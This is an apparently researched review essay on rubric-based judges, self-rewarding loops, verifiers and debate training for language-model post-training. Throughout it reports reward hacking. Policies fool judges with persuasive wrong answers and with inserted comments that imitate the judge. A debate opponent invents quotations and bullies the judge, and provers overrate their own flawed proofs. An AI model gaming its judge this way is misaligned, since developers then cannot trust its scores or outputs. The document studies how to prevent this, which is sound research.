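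The comparison with the Skywork reward model is less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. The checklist did better on detailed instructions, but the reward model did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. This fits the argument that a learned reward captures general qualities that are hard to list. The Skywork model tested is also older than the version trained on 26 million comparisons.

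On RewardBench, a static test, the Skywork model scored 89.9 on difficult chat comparisons and 93.0 on safety, while the checklist scored 80.7 and 71.4. Yet the policy trained on the Skywork model's choices got worse at FollowBench, another case in which static accuracy did not predict the result of training.

This experiment gave the policy little chance to exploit the judge, because the policy learned from a fixed set of answers and couldn't keep searching for new weaknesses. Even so, early versions led some policies to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. In response, Viswanathan and colleagues gave every checklist the same maximum-weight item, which required the answer to address the request directly and in a suitable tone. Checking every item also took about four days on eight high-end processors. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than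 half, but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

### Errors among the best answers

A model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone tends to list the obvious requirements. Once the policy's answers meet all of them, the judge can no longer tell the good ones from the excellent ones. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that mistakes in scoring answers at this level are the main cause of overoptimisation.

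Their argument starts with what reinforcement learning would produce if it worked perfectly. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to:

original probability × exp(score / β)

When the penalty β is 0.1, an answer scored 1.0 gains 148 times as much weight as one scored 0.5. The lower the penalty, the more the policy concentrates on the answers that the judge scores highest, so the judge's mistakes about low-scoring answers soon have little effect.

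Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the result when true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table applies it to a perfect judge, a judge that reverses the order of the worse half of answers, and a judge that reverses the order of the better half. Both flawed judges have 75% static accuracy on random pairs. Each cell gives the chance that the trained policy's answer beats a random answer from the starting model.

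| β | Perfect judge | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

A policy trained with the judge that misranks weak answers soon becomes as good as one trained with the perfect judge. With the other flawed judge, quality rises a little and then falls back towards chance, much as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In the formula, an answer's influence depends on the judge's score for it, so a terrible answer ranked at the top lowers quality even more than a mediocre one ranked there. The persuasive wrong answers in the earlier worked example were misranked in this way.

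To fix these mistakes, a developer needs examples of excellent answers, which the policy rarely writes. Stronger models can supply them, but a reward model that learns from a small number may pick up the stronger models' style rather than what makes their answers good. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 such answers didn't help a reward model guide the policy, though they accept that training on millions can work. They expect a rubric to avoid rewarding style because it lists only what matters to quality.

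Their method refines the rubric in steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt.
2. A judge scores a pool of answers from strong models with that rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or sharpens criteria to separate them.
4. The judge scores the pool again, and the process repeats with the new top two.

In one medical case, two strong answers tied at first. A new criterion required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did.

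Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with rubrics at different stages of refinement. On medical questions, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of strong answers and pairs of weak ones, counting ties as errors.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weak pairs |
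|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Better examples improved both the policy and the rubric's agreement on strong answers. But the last row has a higher win rate than the row above it despite lower agreement on strong pairs, so something else also matters. An unrefined rubric was not worth using, because training the policy to imitate a strong model's answers gave a win rate of 25.8%.

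In longer training runs on medicine and finance, policies trained with unrefined rubrics, or rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer but eventually declined too, so refinement delayed overoptimisation without preventing it.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that differences between the rubric writer's and final judge's preferences couldn't distort the results, but weaknesses common to both roles would stay hidden. Expert-written benchmarks in both fields showed the same pattern, which makes the finding more convincing. However, the study compared better rubrics with worse ones, so it doesn't establish that rubrics resist overoptimisation better than single reward models.

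### Writing criteria from contrasting answers

Several methods, including Zhang and colleagues', use differences between answers to find criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues had four small models answer each request, then asked a larger model to list every way those answers could fail. Policies trained with these checklists scored 75.3 on FollowBench, compared with 72.8 for policies trained with checklists written from the request alone. The two groups' scores on InFoBench were almost the same.

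In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues derive criteria from pairs of answers in which one is already known to be better. One request is to make "I was delighted to hear from you" negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". A model that sees only the request would probably write the hard rule that the sentence must be negative, which both answers satisfy. Comparing the answers reveals a further principle, that the rest of the meaning should stay the same.

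Liu, Xu and colleagues then have a model judge the pair again using the new rubric, and they keep the rubric only if the model picks the answer already known to be better. They trained one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. Together, the two models, with 8 billion parameters each, averaged 70.1 on a group of judge benchmarks, while the best earlier judge of similar size averaged 61.7. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model that wrote and applied its own rubric averaged only 57.7. The models therefore needed training to learn which criteria separate good answers from bad ones.

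The filter can also preserve bias. If people chose the longer answer because it was longer, a rubric that rewards extra detail will pass and a rubric that rewards brevity will fail. Single reward models chose the preferred answers in the medical and science parts of the dataset, so some of these rubrics describe what a reward model had already learned.

Many generated criteria add little. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that most rubrics in existing data had at least seven items. When they deleted a few items at random and retrained the judge, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%. In their own method, a model analyses each answer and quotes the passages that support its analysis, and the differences between the answers are then turned into a short rubric. Using rubrics from a model trained on 3,000 examples, an unmodified 8-billion-parameter judge averaged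 85.8% on three benchmarks, slightly above the 85.2% of the best earlier judge in their comparison. These are all static tests, so they don't show how well a policy would learn from the shorter rubrics.

### Sending exact criteria to code

Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write a program for a checklist item only when the model was highly confident that code could check the item exactly. They averaged the program's result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score. Adding programs raised the policy's FollowBench score from 73.8 to 75.3, but the score on format requirements, where code should help most, fell from 68.7 to 64.0, while the score on content requirements rose from 55.2 to 66.4. When they started from a model with no previous training in following instructions, adding programs lowered the overall score from 55.3 to 51.7. Code gives consistent results, but it can check the wrong thing,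 as in the Spanish example, where the program passed the jumble of fragments.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine a rubric score, a score from programs that check exact requirements, and a score for the answer as a whole. They include the overall score because separate criteria can miss how the parts of an answer work together, which is also an argument for a single reward model. On RewardBench 2, a Qwen3.5 judge scored 80.0 alone and 85.1 with the combined method, just above the standard Skywork judge's 84.1. On exact instructions, its score rose from 61.8 to 71.0 with the combined method.

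*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work more strictly, for questions about images. Its rubrics label each criterion as exact or fuzzy. For an exact criterion, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model extracts the time from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct time. The model isn't shown the correct time, so it can't copy it by mistake. For a fuzzy criterion, a judge reads the answer and a written reference and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge isn't shown the image, because it might then work out the solution itself and give credit for something that isn't in the answer.

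To test this design, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 bad answers and measured how often the system gave them credit they hadn't earned.

| Type of bad answer | With programs | Without programs |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Designed to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% |

Without programs, the system was slightly more accurate on ordinary answers, at 95.3% compared with 95.0%. A developer who looked only at static accuracy might have removed the programs and given the policy more errors to exploit.

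Answers designed to fool the judge earned undeserved credit on 21.4% of exact criteria, even though programs checked them, and on only 13.7% of fuzzy ones. The program compares values reliably, but a language model has to find the value first, and a misleading answer can trick the model.

Policies trained with this system averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for policies rewarded only for the final answer. Their gains also lasted for more of the training run. Yu and colleagues didn't compare the system with a single reward model. They identify the rubrics as a possible bottleneck, because other models write the rubrics before training begins and the rubrics don't improve along with the policy.

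## The case for improving the judge in rounds

A rubric fixed before training has the same weakness as a fixed reward model, because the judge's standards stay the same while the policy keeps changing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about an experiment at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong enough training will lead the policy to exploit the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the process prevents it. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model acts as the judge.) This is a hypothesis, but it fits the experiments in which policies came to exploit their judges. The third camp concludes that judging has to improve along with the policy.

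Repeating the training does not by itself make a judge more accurate. If a judge overrates confident answers and learns only from its own verdicts, another round provides nothing to correct that bias. Each round has to add information that the judge lacked or wasn't using, so the value of repeated rounds depends largely on where that information comes from.

### New labels for new answers

In the oldest loop, people compare some of the policy's latest answers. The developer retrains the judge on these comparisons, trains the policy against the new judge for a while, and then asks people to compare the next batch. Each round adds human feedback on the answers the policy currently writes, so if the policy has learned to pad its answers, people can reject the padded ones in the next batch.

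In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. When they instead collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) points out that human labels go out of date as models improve. Replacing the labels is expensive, especially where only experts can judge. The returns from repeated retraining would probably diminish too. Under Gao and colleagues' untested formula, retraining ten times would bring only about 3.3 times the benefit of retraining twice.

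New labels can't correct a judge's mistake if the people labeling make the same mistake, either. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers approved about two-thirds of the trained policy's wrong arguments, so training the judge on another round of their verdicts would probably have taught it to approve those arguments too.

### Judges that learn from their own verdicts

In 2024, researchers at Meta tried to do without new human labels. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, as both policy and judge. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. Each later round had four steps:

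1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests.
2. The policy writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model, now acting as the judge, scores each answer out of 5 three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and the policy trains on it by direct preference optimisation.

The resulting model then wrote and judged the answers for the next round. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

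| Model | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human-written answers only | 65.1% | – |
| Also trained on the judging examples | 78.7% | 9.9% |
| After one round of self-judging | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% |

The judge improved even though the rounds added no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues think this is because judging requires following instructions, and the model was getting better at that. However, the two rounds of self-judging added only 3.0 points of agreement, while the examples based on human rankings had added 13.6. The model's answers also more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the higher win rate. The model made little progress in maths and logic, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off in practice.

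This loop receives no outside information about quality after the start. The loop can help a model make better use of what it already knows, but it can also entrench mistakes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. If training matches its target exactly, each round squares the odds between any two answers. Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. After three rounds, the odds are about 26 to 1 and the first answer has a probability of 96%, whether or not it is right. This is an extreme case, because a judge that reasons before it scores can reject the answer the model initially favoured.

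*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to train judging directly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote answers, judged them, and then judged its own verdicts as a meta-judge. It wrote seven answers to each request and judged each one 11 times. The researchers took the answer whose scores varied most and had the model compare its verdicts on that answer. The best and worst verdicts formed a training pair for judging. When answers had similar scores, the researchers favoured shorter ones to keep answers from getting longer.

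After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so training the judge helped. But the meta-judge soon became biased toward higher scores. It chose the verdict with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and then trained only the policy.

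Wang, Kulikov and colleagues obtained labels that didn't depend on the judge's verdicts. A model writes a normal answer to a request, then writes a similar request and a good answer to that. If the original request is how to freeze soup, the altered one might be how to reheat frozen soup. The second answer reads well but misses the original question, so the researchers can label it as worse without having anyone compare the two. The judge writes 15 verdicts on each pair, with reasoning, and the researchers keep one that picks the better answer. They then train the original model on these verdicts, and the resulting judge writes the verdicts for the next round.

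The judge's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 83.9 after one round and to 88.3 after five. Its agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The way Wang, Kulikov and colleagues built the training pairs may explain the difference. A judge trained on these pairs learns to notice answers to the wrong question, but learns less about which of two relevant answers people would prefer.

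### Checking the flaws that a judge reports

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in maths, and proposes having the model judge each step. An answer key can't score a mathematical proof, because the reasoning is what matters. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore wanted a judge that could find a proof's flaws without a reference solution. They trained it using expert labels in the early rounds and automatic labels later.

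They collected 17,503 problems, mainly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Shao and colleagues then trained a judge, which they call a verifier, to describe a proof's flaws and give it a score. If the output had the right format, the verifier's reward was:

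1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof that the expert scored 0 therefore gets a reward of 0.5.

This reward has a loophole. If a proof wrongly assumes that a function is continuous, a verifier that gives it 0 for a nonexistent arithmetic error still gets full reward. To close the loophole, experts also rated the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-judge on those ratings to check whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score.

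Shao and colleagues multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-judge's rating, so the verifier no longer gained by inventing flaws. On proofs held back from training, the meta-judge's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were as accurate as before. Because the meta-judge's ratings were also part of the training reward, the improvement in quality may be smaller than it looks.

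The verifier could now supply the reward for a policy that writes proofs, the prover. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same output tended to call it correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the prover for assessing its own work accurately:

Reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis

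The verifier scores the proof. The accuracy of the self-score is calculated by the same rule as the verifier's reward, and a meta-judge rates the quality of the self-analysis. The table shows the highest possible reward in five cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
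| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw earns a higher reward than hiding it, and fixing it earns an even higher one. The best strategy is therefore to look for flaws and fix them before giving the final proof.

As the prover improved, the flaws in its proofs became harder to find, and the verifier could miss them in a single reading. Those proofs were the most useful ones for retraining the verifier, but they were also the slowest for experts to label. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by using more computing power:

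1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. When an analysis reports flaws, the meta-judge checks several times whether they are real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported flaw passes, the proof gets a score of 1. Shao and colleagues discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

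If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, 16 independent analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. More analyses also produce more false alarms, so a meta-judge is needed to check each reported flaw, which is easier than finding one. But repeated analyses by one model are far from independent, and this procedure gives a flawed proof full marks if the verifier misses the flaw every time.

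In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced all human labels. The new information in those rounds came from extra computation, although the meta-judge still relied on what it had learned from experts. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but don't give the rate of agreement.

Each round first improved the verifier, then trained a prover that started as a copy of it. The next round's verifier started from a model that combined the skills of writing and checking proofs. The final prover could therefore also check proofs, and it did both at test time.

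Mathematicians graded the model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computing power. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

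People graded the contest proofs, so the prover can't have got its scores merely by learning to fool its own verifier. That makes these scores the strongest evidence for improving a judge in rounds. But Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparison prover against a fixed verifier, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from the rounds.

### Training a rubric writer and a judge together

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to written criteria. Its system, Rubric-ARM, builds on *OpenRubrics* and, like it, first trains a rubric writer and a judge separately to imitate examples. It then uses reinforcement learning to train both models towards the same goal, choosing the answer that the dataset marks as preferred.

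The training alternates between two phases. In the first phase, the rubric writer stays fixed and writes one rubric for each comparison. The judge earns a reward of 1 for choosing the preferred answer, plus a reward for addressing every criterion in the required format. In the second phase, the judge stays fixed, and the rubric writer earns 1 if the judge chooses the preferred answer using the new rubric. Each cycle uses a new part of the dataset.

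In one test case, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. The first answer discusses armed conflict, and the second discusses thumb wars. An earlier reasoning judge chose the first answer, and another produced confused reasoning and chose neither. Rubric-ARM's first criterion required the answer to directly address whether a thumb war is violent, and its judge chose the second answer.

If the judge and the rubric writer were trained at the same time, each would be learning from a model that kept changing. Xu, Liu and colleagues therefore train them in separate phases, starting with the judge. A weak judge would give the rubric writer a noisy reward, because it may choose wrongly despite a good rubric, and a judge that guesses will be right half the time even with a useless one. The table gives average scores on a group of static tests.

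| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model writing and applying rubrics | 58.9 |
| Imitation only (*OpenRubrics*) | 70.1 |
| Alternating training, rubric writer first | 72.4 |
| Alternating training, judge first | 74.8 |
| The same, with a majority vote of five verdicts | 76.2 |

Training the rubric writer first lowered accuracy most on exact instructions, where it was 24.4% instead of 41.9%. Removing the format reward lowered accuracy there almost as much, probably because the judge began to skip criteria.

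Rubric-ARM was also useful for training other models. Xu, Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. Its average score on tests of instruction following and general chat rose from 46.8 to 55.4 with Rubric-ARM as the judge, and to 52.3 with RM-R1, an earlier reasoning judge. In a separate experiment, they had the policy write new answers, used Rubric-ARM to choose the better ones, and trained it on those choices. They did this for three rounds, and the average score improved in each.

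All the information in this loop comes from existing preference labels. Alternating training makes better use of them but, like the filter in *OpenRubrics*, can preserve their biases. Xu, Liu and colleagues also stop updating both models before they train the policy. Rubric-ARM is a better judge to start with, but it doesn't adapt if the policy finds a weakness in it.

### An opponent that attacks each answer

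In Google DeepMind's experiment, the developers keep the judge fixed and instead train an opponent to attack each answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in an August paper with the same title as Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post.

A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both solver and opponent. The solver answers a competition-style maths problem, then the opponent reads the solution and writes a short critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reads both texts and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. It judges each exchange eight times, and the solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the opponent gets 0.25.

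Both roles can reason privately before writing the text that the judge sees. Training updates the model in both roles, so the opponent can keep improving as the solver does. The new information comes from the model's own ability to find mistakes, which the opponent has a strong incentive to use. After training, developers need only the solver's first answer and can discard the opponent.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained one set of policies with the judge but no opponent, and a separate policy on the known answers. Apart from training that policy, they used the known answers only to measure accuracy.

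| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with an opponent | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate raised the peak by 2.1 points, about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the known answers. That percentage is imprecise because both differences are small and the last row comes from a single training run. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because on a fuzzy task a developer has no accuracy curve to show when to stop training.

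When trained without an opponent, the solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When trained with an opponent, the solver didn't develop this habit, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

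Training the opponent seems to be essential. In preliminary experiments, adding critiques from a fixed model worked about as well as using the judge alone, or worse. Changing how the judge saw the solutions didn't help either. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the policy exploited it sooner, and when the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

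Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge more quickly, but letting the solver answer the critique in a second turn brought accuracy almost back to the level of the standard judge with one critique. The extra turn did not help with the standard judge.

### The opponent can exploit the judge too

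In early runs with no limit on critique length, the opponent wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. They think models trained by debate without such limits will exploit the judge by default.

Even with a limit, the opponent used bold text and capital letters and insisted that the judge reject solutions for supposedly catastrophic errors. With the weakened judge, it often invented quotations from the solution. In most runs, Kenton and colleagues had instructed the opponent to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose only when the solver lost, and by late in training it rarely conceded.

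Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the opponent to a determined defence lawyer, who argues the case whatever the truth. They don't mind if it lies, provided the solver learns to write correct solutions that survive the attack. A word limit stops the opponent from overwhelming the judge, but it may also stop the opponent from explaining a subtle error, which they count among the method's main drawbacks. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, was less encouraging because the critic increasingly won with spurious objections, even though the solver became more accurate.

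The judge may also ignore a good critique. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the opponent and used the known answers to set its reward. The opponent learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the opponent to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

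The experiment covers only maths problems with known answers, where the judge can redo any calculation that an opponent says is wrong. The judge can't check in the same way whether a reply to a worried patient sounds dismissive, so debate may work less well on fuzzy tasks.

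## Does splitting a judgement make it more accurate?

An opponent in a debate and a rubric both narrow the judge's task, to one possible error or one criterion at a time. Both depend on the idea that judges answer narrow questions better than broad ones. Averaging a rubric's verdicts can also improve accuracy, because errors on separate criteria can cancel out. They cancel less the more often the judge makes the same mistake on several criteria.

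### What averaging can remove

Suppose a judge scores an answer on K criteria, and each score contains an error with variance v. The errors on any two criteria have a correlation of c, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the summed errors is then K terms of v, one for each criterion, plus K(K − 1) terms of cv, one for each ordered pair. Averaging divides the sum by K, so it divides the variance by K²:

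error variance of the average = v(1 + (K − 1)c) / K

The table gives the share of v that remains.

| Number of criteria | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| 30 | 3% | 32% | 61% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 60% |

With c at 0.3, averaging ten criteria leaves 37% of the variance. Using thirty lowers that only to 32%, and adding more can't bring it below 30%. Thirty criteria also take about three times as much compute as ten if each one needs its own call to the judge.

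Bhattarai and colleagues analysed the case where errors are independent. To allow for unequal weights, they replace K with an effective number of criteria:

M_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The five criteria in the earlier sodium bicarbonate example have weights of 1.0, 1.0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, so they are equivalent to 3.9² / 3.39 = 4.5 equally weighted criteria. Averaging them would leave 22% of the error variance if their errors were independent, but 46% if the correlation between errors were c = 0.3. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that averaging does not remove correlated and systematic errors. Their judge scores every criterion in a single call, so one misreading of an answer can affect several scores.

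Averaging also shrinks real differences. If two answers differ by 1 point on one criterion and match on the other nine, their averages differ by only 0.1. With c = 0.3, the typical error in an average is 61% of the error in a single score, so the difference is harder to detect in the average than in the score for that one criterion. Averaging therefore works best when the better answer is better in many ways, and worst when one fatal flaw separates two otherwise similar answers.

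### How correlated a judge's errors are

One source of correlated errors is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression raises or lowers the scores for every trait. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 language models that scored essays. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so the study measured the correlation between trait scores that remained after allowing for this. It averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. If these figures approximate c, ten criteria would leave about 34% of the variance with the average judge, about as much as three independent criteria would. With the most affected judge, 54% would remain.

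People showed at least as strong a halo effect as the models on the two sets of essays where the study could compare them under the same marking scheme. On the first set, the median model had a correlation of 0.19, and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median model had 0.37, and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59.

A developer might try to lower c by giving each criterion to a different model. The nearest evidence, from panels in which several models answer the same question, suggests that the models would still share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models had an average error correlation of 0.206 on pairs from RewardBench. By the formula above, their ten verdicts were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391, which made nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.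 All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

Judges can also make the same errors because they use the same rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. Possible causes include applying the rubric too literally and unwritten conventions that human raters follow but the models haven't learned.

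A mistake by the rubric's author can affect every criterion. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish while asking for help improving their Spanish. A rubric that takes the request at face value would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary, which this user doesn't need. Splitting that rubric into twenty criteria would make its scores more consistent, but it would still measure the wrong thing.

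Something similar seems to have happened in *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), where a model edited rubrics to make them clearer without seeing any human labels. The rubrics contained 75 narrow criteria across three datasets. After the edits, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people than before.

### What studies of human raters found

Psychologists have compared split and overall judgements for decades, and some of their strongest results are about how to combine information already collected. Suppose a university wants to predict applicants' later grades from test scores and other numbers. A formula with weights fitted to past students' results usually predicts better than an expert who weighs the same numbers intuitively. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presented evidence that the weights don't need to be fitted.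 Formulas with cruder weights also beat intuition, and giving every number the same weight worked well.

*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells one of his examples, a rule that uses only two numbers. The rule predicts that a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they argue. In a colleague's data on 42 couples, it was right for all 12 unhappy couples and 28 of the 30 happy ones.

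*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies of hiring and university admissions. Predictions were consistently worse when people combined the information holistically than when a mechanical rule combined it, even if the people were experts who knew the job and the organisation. For job performance, using a mechanical rule improved prediction by more than 50%.

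These results support combining scores by a rule once the scores exist. They apply less directly to rubrics, whose inputs are a judge's opinions rather than test results. Fuzzy tasks also have no later outcome, such as a student's grades, to show which method was right.

Experiments on splitting the rating itself have therefore often measured whether raters agree. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to adopt separate ratings for research proposals because nobody had tested them on scientific material. In response, *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) asked people to rate convention talks either overall or on each of five criteria. Raters who used the separate criteria agreed more in four of the six sessions, and three of these differences were statistically significant. For posters, the advantage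 was not significant. Averaging five ratings removes some noise, so agreement could rise even if no individual rating became more accurate.

In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (2010), Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues had people evaluate colleges and job applicants. For colleges, the sum of separate ratings followed the listed characteristics more closely than an overall rating did. It also matched people's choices between pairs better in a set of 10, but not in a set of 60. Participants still preferred giving overall ratings. Separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics, which fits the researchers' suspicion that overall ratings make it easier to include considerations that are appealing but shouldn't count. For a language model, these would include length and fluency.

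Splitting a judgement can improve it by some measures but not others. In a study summarised in Alpha Architect's *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* (2013), 115 workers rated their own jobs on 13 scales. Combining separate ratings with a formula improved agreement between workers. But their overall ratings were just as stable over time and just as close to the ratings of supervisors and job analysts. *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997) also found that the value of splitting depends on what the judgements are compared with.

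Splitting a judgement may also help more when the rater knows less about the problem. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), 151 people answered either a direct question or the same question in parts. Those who answered in parts made better judgements, especially on problems that people knew little about. This fits the medical experiments in which rubrics helped the weakest judge most.

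In a talk about evaluating teaching and grading complex work, Sadler argued that criteria fixed in advance have weak theoretical support and often lead to unsound judgements. Under the holistic approach he described, an assessor judges the work as a whole and then gives reasons. This at least avoids forcing unusual work into categories that somebody chose before seeing it.

### Direct comparisons with language models

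In April 2026, *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* noted that researchers still knew too little about how holistic and split judging compare across fields. Some results so far favour splitting, while others favour holistic judging.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) is one of the cleaner comparisons. Four models judged how well reference material supported an answer, using two closely matched prompts. With one, they split the answer into small claims and checked each; with the other, they assessed the answer as a whole. On 400 examples from ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, assessing the whole answer was more accurate for every model, by 7.25 to 15.5 points. On QAMPARI, where answers are often long lists, it was ahead by 1.75 to 7 points. It also used fewer tokens on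 both.

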